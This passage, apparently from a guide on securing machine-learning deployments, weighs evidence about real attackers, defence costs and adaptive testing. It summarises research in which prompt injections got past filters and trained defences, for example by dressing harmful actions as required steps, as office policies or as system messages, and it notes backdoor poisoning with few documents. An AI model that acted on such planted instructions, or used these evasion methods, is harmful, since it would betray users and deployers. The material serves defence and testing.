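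The 10 per cent is an assumption, and real figures are hard to find. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They had only the messages that recipients recognised and reported, so nobody can count the ones that fooled the recipients too.

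Public records have similar gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, held 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But when *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports of AI security incidents with new ones, the total was only 32. Published accounts also tended to leave out crucial details about the company and the application, so other deployers could learn little from them. Thirty-two incidents are too few to estimate how common attacks are, and such a small number is also a reason to doubt claims that attacks are widespread.

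A deployer can get better evidence by looking for what its system missed. Suppose the port opens 6,000 unflagged containers at random and finds no contraband. If smugglers were using the concealment on the scale described earlier, with 500 missed loads in a million containers, the chance of finding nothing would be about 5 per cent. If they weren't using it, the chance would be about 74 per cent, because the system misses some ordinary loads anyway. Finding nothing would therefore lower the probability of a concealment campaign on that scale from 50 to about 6 per cent. The search would take officers 60 days at 100 containers a day, so the port would have to spread it over a year or more.

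### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

The best-known objection is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from universities and companies, including Meta and the antivirus maker Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also ran the study of a commercial phishing detector that NIST describes. Most of the pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, they found tricks that people had known for decades.

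They argue that researchers study models while attackers face whole systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers, each with a mix of machine learning and other methods. The early layers stop attacks that depend on many queries, so few events reach the deep neural networks at the bottom. The system also responds after a delay and combines results from several layers. A spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or that machine learning was involved.

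Skill also matters more than researchers tend to assume. In a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages from a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach, but most papers would rank it lower because they count queries and not working time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

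A team mostly from Microsoft Research reached a similar view after examining deployed systems with millions of users (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*). The team had full access to the systems, but its attacks seldom worked on the first try. The weaknesses it found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models.

This is strong evidence about how attackers work, and it should change what deployers test for. But "real attackers don't compute gradients" is no reason for deployers to relax, because it isn't evidence that attackers are absent. The phishing pages came from real criminals, and some of their crude alterations confused the detector. Evtimov and colleagues judged unsophisticated attacks to be more likely than computed ones and just as hard to defend against.

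The claim about gradients is also hard to prove. An altered web page looks much the same whether its author guessed, searched at random or computed gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues call the task a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide, and accept that some real attackers may compute gradients. The distinction may not matter much to a deployer. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking Gmail's file sorter could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients.

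Lower costs could also change attackers' habits. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature is more expensive than computing the changes. AI agents are now good at building software tools, so a finding based on criminals' behaviour in 2022 may not hold for much longer.

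### Are the published attacks practical?

Specialists in network intrusion detection, which monitors network traffic for signs of a break-in, make a more technical objection. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that outsiders normally see neither the detector's scores nor its decisions, which rules out attacks that rely on querying it.

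An attacker also has to turn a change in the detector's input numbers into a change in real traffic. For example, a detector might use the length of the longest packet (packets are small units of data sent over a network). An attacker can lengthen a packet, but the change has to survive the detector's processing, and the traffic still has to carry out the attack. Many papers skip this step and edit the numbers directly. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, continuous retraining also made gradient attacks less effective, even though the new training data contained no examples of attacks.

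All of this counts against assuming a white-box attacker by default, as RAND's trouble with printed patches did. But elShehaby and Matrawy still list two kinds of attack as practical: changing traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results, and preparing the attack on a surrogate model. Outsiders can also query a detector they have bought, as the Black Basta gang did with other security products. And if a detector constantly learns from recent traffic, a patient attacker can influence its training.

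The practitioner surveys also indicate that researchers have often assumed attackers have more access than they would in practice. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 per cent of respondents to Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey allowed a number in that range. Most allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, but fewer than 11 per cent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.

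It was fair to criticize these mismatches in 2023, but newer attacks need far fewer resources, so deployers can no longer dismiss the threat just because older papers assumed huge ones. Liu and colleagues' attack on image services took about 20 queries on average, which many of the systems with a query limit below 100 would allow. Souly and colleagues' backdoor took only 250 documents.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners' experience of attacks, found cases of both evasion and poisoning. The respondents worried more about ordinary security problems, such as stolen access. When they considered an attack irrelevant, it was often for the good reason that their set-up made it infeasible.

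Lack of knowledge is a worse reason for being unconcerned. Only 28.7 per cent of the respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and those who knew more were more concerned. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes earlier interviews in which most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Practitioners' lack of concern is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Knowledge alone may not lead to action, though. In the 2023 survey, people who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders any less access.

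### What defences cost

Even a real attacker may not be worth defending against. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case with a simple model. A robust model is one that an attacker cannot easily fool, and it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

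z = A · p.

If a standard model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. It may also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train. Under these conditions, most companies should keep their standard models.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. If c_a is the cost of a mistake on an attack and c_n the cost of an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

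c_a · p · (A − z) = c_n · (1 − p) · z.

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model in the example is worthwhile as long as its accuracy stays above about 86 per cent. At the port, a missed load of cocaine might cost thousands of times as much as opening a container of tiles. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

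Their paper is also less sceptical about attackers than its title suggests. One of its cases is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, in which criminals used stolen photographs and faked videos to get past face recognition and obtained $77 million. The paper recommends registering people in person or using other means of identification, which makes sense only if the office expects attackers. The paper rates poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, but it left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the abuse of Tay, which a deployer would also have to clean up after.

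Defences don't always reduce accuracy by much. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 versions of an intrusion detector. A network with few layers and few features resisted gradient attacks better than deeper networks trained on examples of attacks, and it still recognised ordinary traffic almost perfectly. The tests used one dataset and only gradient attacks, so they don't show how well the simpler network would resist cruder attacks.

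Deciding how open a system should be is harder. A deployer that hides scores and reasons gives attackers less information to exploit, but it also leaves honest people unable to challenge a mistake. Chang and colleagues list access to a medical system's explanations as something an attacker can exploit, yet doctors need those explanations to judge whether the system is right. Closed systems are also difficult for outside researchers to test. An insurer that withholds its reasons from 10,000 honest customers to slow down ten fraudsters may be doing more harm than good. The argument for assuming an attacker doesn't settle how much to disclose, because it doesn't support any particular defence.

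### Matching effort to risk

The argument for assuming an attacker fails for some systems because nobody has a motive to attack them. For example, nobody gains if a canteen's AI forecast of how many lunches to cook is wrong, so the canteen's managers can concentrate on ordinary errors. That would change if the canteen began using the forecast to set its payments to a caterer, because the caterer would then benefit from a high forecast.

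The argument also weakens when the people who would gain from an attack can't affect the evidence, as with sealed sensors that only the deployer's own staff handle. It is also weaker when an attack would work only once, or when a later check would catch the error before it did harm. Making the same assumption for every system would either waste money on protecting the canteen or leave the port exposed, so it makes more sense to vary the strength of the assumption from system to system.

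| Assumption | When it fits | Example | Attacker to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Nobody gains from an error, or those who gain have no access | Canteen forecast | None, until the output gets a new use |
| Moderate | Many people could gain a little by changing their own inputs | Small insurance claims | People who try a few simple or copied tricks |
| Full | Errors are very costly or irreversible, or attackers can test and reuse a method | Cargo screening, malware analysis, military targeting | A group that studies the system, adapts to its defences and may have inside help |

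Within a grade, a rough estimate of expected loss can help to set the budget:

expected yearly loss = P · n · (s₁ − s₀) · c.

P is the probability that somebody attacks the system during the year, n is the number of attempts if they do, s₁ − s₀ is how much the attack raises the chance of success, and c is the deployer's cost per success.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a group will submit 200 false claims in a year, that the group's method raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points, and that each false claim costs $5,000. The expected loss is 0.3 × 200 × 0.4 × $5,000, or $120,000 a year. A defence that costs $30,000 a year and halves the attack's effect saves $60,000, for a net gain of $30,000. But if it also delays 2,000 honest claims a year, at a cost of $20 each, the insurer loses $10,000 overall and should look for a better defence.

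P is the least reliable number here, but a deployer can often avoid estimating it precisely by working out how high it must be to justify a precaution. If a $200,000 precaution would reliably prevent a $50 million loss, it pays for itself as long as the yearly probability of that loss is above 0.4 per cent. Evidence of motive and access may be enough to show that the true probability is higher. Expected loss is a poor guide, however, when one loss could ruin the deployer or kill somebody, and in those cases the deployer should accept a precaution that costs more than the expected loss.

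P also changes as attacks get cheaper and the system's decisions become more valuable, so the deployer has to revise it. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of every system's predictions, which gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If reviewers check 300 random cases and find no attack, the deployer can be 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than about 1 per cent of inputs. This works only if the reviewers would recognise an attack. For the port, a limit of 1 per cent would be far too high, since it would allow for 10,000 attacks in every million containers.

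## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Suppose the customs service buys a filter that blocks declarations containing planted instructions. The supplier tested it on 1,000 known examples, and it blocked 990. A smuggler who learns about the filter won't send any of those examples. He will reword his text until something gets through, and the supplier's test doesn't measure how long that will take.

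An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, testers assume that the attacker has this knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. The designers had said these defences could withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning they left the model's errors in place but made the gradient useless for finding them.

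One of the seven defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the attacker can't use the gradient to tell which way to change the pixel. The designers reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as usual but calculated the gradient as if the row changed smoothly with brightness, and accuracy fell to zero.

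Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers had considered an attack on the full range of random variations computationally impossible, and reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the variations and again reduced accuracy to zero. In all, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

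They also listed signs that a tester's attack is faulty. White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, so they should never do worse. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because he can replace it with a different one. If he fails, the attack is faulty and the test is no evidence that the defence works.

### Adversarial training

The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. In the better of the two, they look for

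the θ that minimises E[ max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ that change no pixel by more than ε ],

where θ stands for the numbers the model learns and ℓ measures its error. This is adversarial risk with N(x) restricted to small changes. For each batch of pictures, the developers compute the most harmful change they can find, then adjust θ to reduce the error on the changed pictures. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training needs about eleven times as much computing.

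This model sorted small pictures into ten classes and got 47 per cent right when the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by about 3 per cent. An ordinary model that scored 95 per cent without an attack would get almost none right under the same attack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to small changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

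Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developers used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training against changes that are small by one measure gives only limited protection against changes that are small by another, and a smuggler who turns a pallet around doesn't need to keep the change small by either. The port could search over packings instead of pixel changes, but it would need software that predicts how each packing looks to the scanner. Even then, the model would be prepared only for packings the software could represent.

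### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. The deployer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

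The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between two labels. If the boundary is a distance d from the image, the share of noisy copies that fall on the image's side is Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p gives d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). If the boundary has any other shape, the attacker has to move the image at least this far before the most common label changes.

A radius of 0.64 is small. It is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a standard test image, it allows each to change by less than 0.2 per cent of the brightness range. An object that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each pixel's three colour values by half that range moves the image by about 43, almost 70 times the radius.

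The guarantee helps even less against a decoy such as an inflatable gun, because the attacker builds an object instead of slightly altering a correctly labelled image. If the software labels the decoy as a real gun, smoothing guarantees only that similar images will get the same wrong label.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, because the deployer can only estimate p from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the deployer can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.6, so a hundred times as much computing roughly doubles it. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides details that the model needs to tell cocaine from tiles. Smoothing suits a deployer whose attackers can make only small changes, such as adding slight errors to a sensor's readings.

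Language models are harder to defend. Researchers haven't agreed on a limit to what an attacker may write, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a declaration. Rando and colleagues therefore see little hope of basing defences for these models on principles as firm as those available for image classifiers.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the 2018 exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Ten were against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's restrictions.

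The attacks all follow the same loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, and using the best ones to improve the next proposals. The loop took four forms. Gradient attacks compute which tokens to change, but they were unreliable on text. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model learns from its scores. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The fourth method was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

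The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported rates near zero. The table gives results for the search attack on AgentDojo, which tests an AI agent that works with messages, calendars and files that may contain hostile text. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
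|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the instructions. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both require almost no extra resources. With some models, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. One successful text presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't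 help against that, because the agent already treats the harmful action as part of the request.

The results for GPT-5 Mini were better. The search succeeded 47 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and 69 per cent against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75 per cent with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would have raised these rates, but did not test this.

#### Filters

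PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters, separate models that classify text as safe or hostile before the main model acts on it. A deployer can add one without changing the main model. But the filter is also a trained model, so an attacker can search for texts that get past both models. In the search attack, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a careful deployer would hide. Contest participants had less information and still succeeded hundreds of times.

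Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office messages. One described a company policy that anyone who moved a meeting had to delete a certain temporary file. A filter strict enough to block that message would also block many honest ones. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four, but with it installed the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 per cent. A port that could use only about half as many summaries might prefer to have officers read the declarations.

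#### Training against injections

Developers can also train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. This usually has fewer drawbacks in everyday use than a filter does. StruQ trains the model to keep instructions and data apart, and Meta SecAlign trains it to resist injections when it works as an agent. The attacking model beat StruQ in every case tried, mostly by imitating system messages. The adaptive search raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign from the reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent.

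Nasr and colleagues compare this with early attempts at adversarial training for images. Training on a fixed list of attacks gave little protection against new ones, and only training that computed new attacks at every step gave lasting protection. That is much harder with text because nobody has an equally reliable way to compute the attacks.

#### Secret checks

MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent tries the same action both times, the material probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the search defeated MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked. The informed attacker added a line telling the agent to ignore the planted instruction if its task was to summarise.

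#### How far the results reach

The 12 defences faced different tests, so their rates don't give a reliable ranking. The contest figures also need care. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably came from who took part and how much they had practised.

People still did better than software. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search, but the best individual also did better than the search, with a success rate of 75 per cent. Most submissions failed, and against MELON no more than 2.4 per cent succeeded on any model, so a deployer looking only at that rate could have thought the defence was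 working.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such designs. This protection comes from how developers build the system, and it suits only some tasks.

### What do current models withstand?

Attackers can also adapt by using a model's replies. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li let one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacker had access to all earlier replies, but the defender processed each message without the previous ones, much as the port's summariser would process each declaration. Attacks succeeded between 0 and 1 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 7.9 and 16.8 per cent within 15 rounds. The conference abstract gives 8.3 to 19 per cent.

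Models with similar average results can have very different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time overall against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 per cent against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus and only 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. The samples were small, and the true rate for Opus in that scenario could be anywhere from 36 to 80 per cent. Even so, the difference is a reason for deployers to test the task they will actually run. In six scenarios, adding one paragraph about where the material came from cut successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70.

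Anthropic published results from fixed and adaptive tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The fixed test used 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from public contests. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5. The success rate was 9.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most of the others.

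The adaptive test gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, 27 against Opus 5 and only seven against Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 had done better than Opus 5 on the fixed test. The difference in tasks may partly explain the reversal, since the fixed test also covered other kinds of work. But in the coding part of the fixed test, attackers with 15 attempts had succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3 per cent of the time.

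Anthropic also ran the adaptive test with probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions. The probes cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent, less than a quarter of the rate without them. An attacker with 200 tries still succeeded in 18 scenarios, almost half the total, down from 31 without probes.

Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers typically lack. The model also had an advantage, because the attacker had trained against earlier Claude models and did not adjust to Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), an upgraded version came out on 9 November, so the rates may already be out of date.

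The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most encouraging result, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also gives an attack success rate of 2 per cent after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed test. Anthropic's later report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to that test and found a rate of 4.8 per cent for the same model, so a low score on a fixed set of attacks may not hold when new ones are added.

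### Detecting poisoned data and backdoors

All the defences so far deal with hostile inputs to a finished model. Defending against poisoning requires searching the training data or the model itself.

Developers often check training data by comparing the numbers a model computes internally for each example with those for other examples carrying the same label, and flagging the outliers. This can expose mislabelled or crudely altered examples. To check a finished model, testers search for a small change that pushes many different inputs to the same label, as a backdoor's trigger does. Developers can also train the model further on data they trust to try to weaken any hidden rule.

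False alarms are a serious problem with large datasets. Suppose a detector finds all 250 poisoned documents in a collection of ten million, but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 clean documents. It flags about 10,000 clean documents, so only one flagged document in 41 is poisoned. The port's smaller records are easier to check. If a detector found all ten of the bribed inspector's false labels among 20,000 inspections and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, officers would have about 210 stored scans to recheck.

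An attacker who knows the detector can choose examples that don't stand out from the clean data. Searching the model for triggers works best when they are small and simple, and may miss one that depends on how several metal rods are arranged. Nasr and colleagues list defences against poisoning and backdoors among those that later attacks have broken. Deployers have good reason to investigate anything a detector finds, but a negative result is weak evidence that the data are clean.

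### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

No real attacker has unlimited time, money and knowledge, so deployers can fairly object that a defence might fail a test that assumes such an attacker and still stop everyone likely to attack them.

Some researchers set no limit on the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence removes the weakness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that a system can be secure if breaking it would take more computing power than any attacker could obtain, as in cryptography, but not if a rented cluster of computers could do the work in a day. A deployer also has to decide whether a defence is worth buying, which depends partly on the attacker's budget.

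In the table of results for Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. At one cent per query, that raises the attacker's cost from 13 to 46 cents, which would deter nobody. If each query required a $5,000 test shipment, the cost would rise from $65,000 to $230,000. A smuggler who attacks the summariser can avoid most of that cost if the summariser runs on a public model he can also use.

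Making attacks harder also reduces the number of attackers. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a useful but limited defence because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. A filter would probably have caught the copied FRUITSHELL comments, for example. An attacker who has to keep trying also takes longer and leaves more traces, which helps only if the deployer keeps records and looks at them.

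Assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defence is more dangerous than assuming that he has a small budget. His budget may stay small for years, but he can learn about the defence from one conversation or one published paper. A deployer that wants a realistic test should therefore limit testers to the number of attempts its attackers could make, but tell them how the defence works.

### Running a sound test

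The tester should start with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For the port, the claim might be that someone who knows how the filter works and can write anything in a declaration can, within 50 attempts, remove a listed chemical from the officer's summary in no more than 5 per cent of cases. The port then freezes the design and lets the testers attack it. If it changes the defence because of what they find, they have to attack the new version too.

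Testers should also combine their attacks. Suppose three attacks each get a different 30 of 100 test loads past the model. The model appears to stop 70 per cent of loads in each test, but a smuggler who can choose the right attack for each load gets 90 through. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs with three attacking models as with the best one alone, although they also made three times as many attempts.

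Automated attacks are easy to repeat after every update, but people find attacks that the software misses. The port could give experienced officers a week to write misleading declarations and pay a bonus for each one that works. It should include outsiders, because staff who chose the defence may not try hard to break it.

Testers also need to check how attacks are scored. Many use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and an attack can fool the judge as well. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence which used the same judge to block bad outputs would get a perfect score by definition. Scoring can also overstate an attack's success. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, because a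 system can resist most attacks by refusing everything, but it would then be useless.

### Reading a supplier's claim

VentureBeat reports that Meta's PromptGuard 2 filter and a second checking program together cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent. That test used a fixed set of attacks, which is the first thing a buyer should check for. In Nasr and colleagues' adaptive test, PromptGuard alone let through 94 per cent of attacks. They did not test the second program, so the combination may do better, but the 1.75 per cent figure is not evidence that it would do better against an attacker who knew about it.

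The buyer also needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the figure counts attempts or scenarios. For a customs service facing a gang that can try repeatedly, a result of 18 of 40 scenarios is much more useful than one of 2.05 per cent of attempts.

How an attack reaches the model also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when hostile instructions reached the model directly in a chat, and higher rates when they arrived through tools and outside content. A declaration is outside content, so the higher rates would be the relevant ones for the port.

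Finally, the buyer should check that the supplier tested the product it is selling. In about half of the coding runs in the fixed test of Fable 5.1, a safety classifier passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Anthropic reports this, and users of the product get the same arrangement. The score therefore measures a combination of models and safeguards, and a deployer that changes any of them needs a new test. Suppliers can also update a model without announcing it, so the contract should require notice of each change, and the port should keep its own set of attacks to run after each notice.

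## How should a deployment be built if its model can be fooled?

No tested defence stops every attack, so a deployer has to plan for the attacks that succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C expects prompt injection to be a permanent risk. Developers can stop SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into database queries, by sending data separately from commands, but language models have no separate channel for data. David C advises deployers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to consider not using a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

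OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives a similar reason for planning ahead. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks swindlers use on people, and a filter that looks for malicious phrases will miss many of these attacks. OpenAI therefore recommends building systems in which a successful manipulation can do only limited harm.

### Limit what a wrong output can cause

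In the port's original design, officers open only the hundred highest-ranked containers, so a container with a low score goes unopened. The port can instead fill some of those hundred places before using the model. Fixed rules might select a new importer's first two shipments and any container named in a tip-off, and a random draw might select a few more. The model would fill the remaining places. A smuggler who fools the model could then still have his container opened, because a rule or the draw might select it.

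A deployer whose system pays out money can cap the amount it approves without human review. If an insurer sets that cap at $500 a claim, a group that submits 200 false claims can take at most $100,000 through automatic approval. Without the cap, the group could take $1 million by claiming $5,000 each time. The group would probably respond by splitting large claims into small ones, so the insurer also needs a cap on the total for each customer and bank account.

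David C passes on the rule that when a language model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An importer may file a declaration and correct it, but may not change risk scores or read a competitor's records. While the summariser reads the importer's text, it should not be able to change those scores or read those records either.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) sorts actions into three tiers. The system may read open data after a basic check of where its inputs came from. It needs a quick confirmation to change the user's own files if the change depends on untrusted data. Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as sending an email or a payment, need full checks and stronger approval. The system should ask for few confirmations because people who see too many start to approve them without reading.

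### Keep untrusted text apart from instructions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The designs follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
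|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong choice from the list, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted material | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document, and a later step combines the restricted answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
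| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify the data that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

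Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these designs by reasoning about how they work, but do not measure their effectiveness. One of their examples is a tool that ranks job applicants. If a single model reads all the CVs together, an applicant can hide an instruction in their CV to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. If a separate call scores each CV, that attack fails, but applicants can still use hidden text to raise their own scores.

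Reading each declaration separately would give the port the same partial protection. A smuggler could no longer use a line of text to make forty-one honest importers look suspicious, but he could still make his own declaration look routine.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on the dual LLM design. Suppose an officer asks the system to summarise a declaration and send the result to the duty officer. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the declaration, have the second model summarise it, and send the summary. The second model reads the declaration but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each use of a tool.

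If the declaration contains an instruction to email the port's records to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step. If the planted text instead gets a stranger's address into a step that sends email, the interpreter can block the message, because the address is labeled as coming from an importer.

An analysis system needs more than this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that planted text in a dual LLM system cannot add an action, but it can make an answer wrong, and the program then uses that answer. CaMeL would protect the port's mailboxes and databases, but the officer would still read the wrong answer the smuggler wants, "Routine shipment of ceramic tiles".

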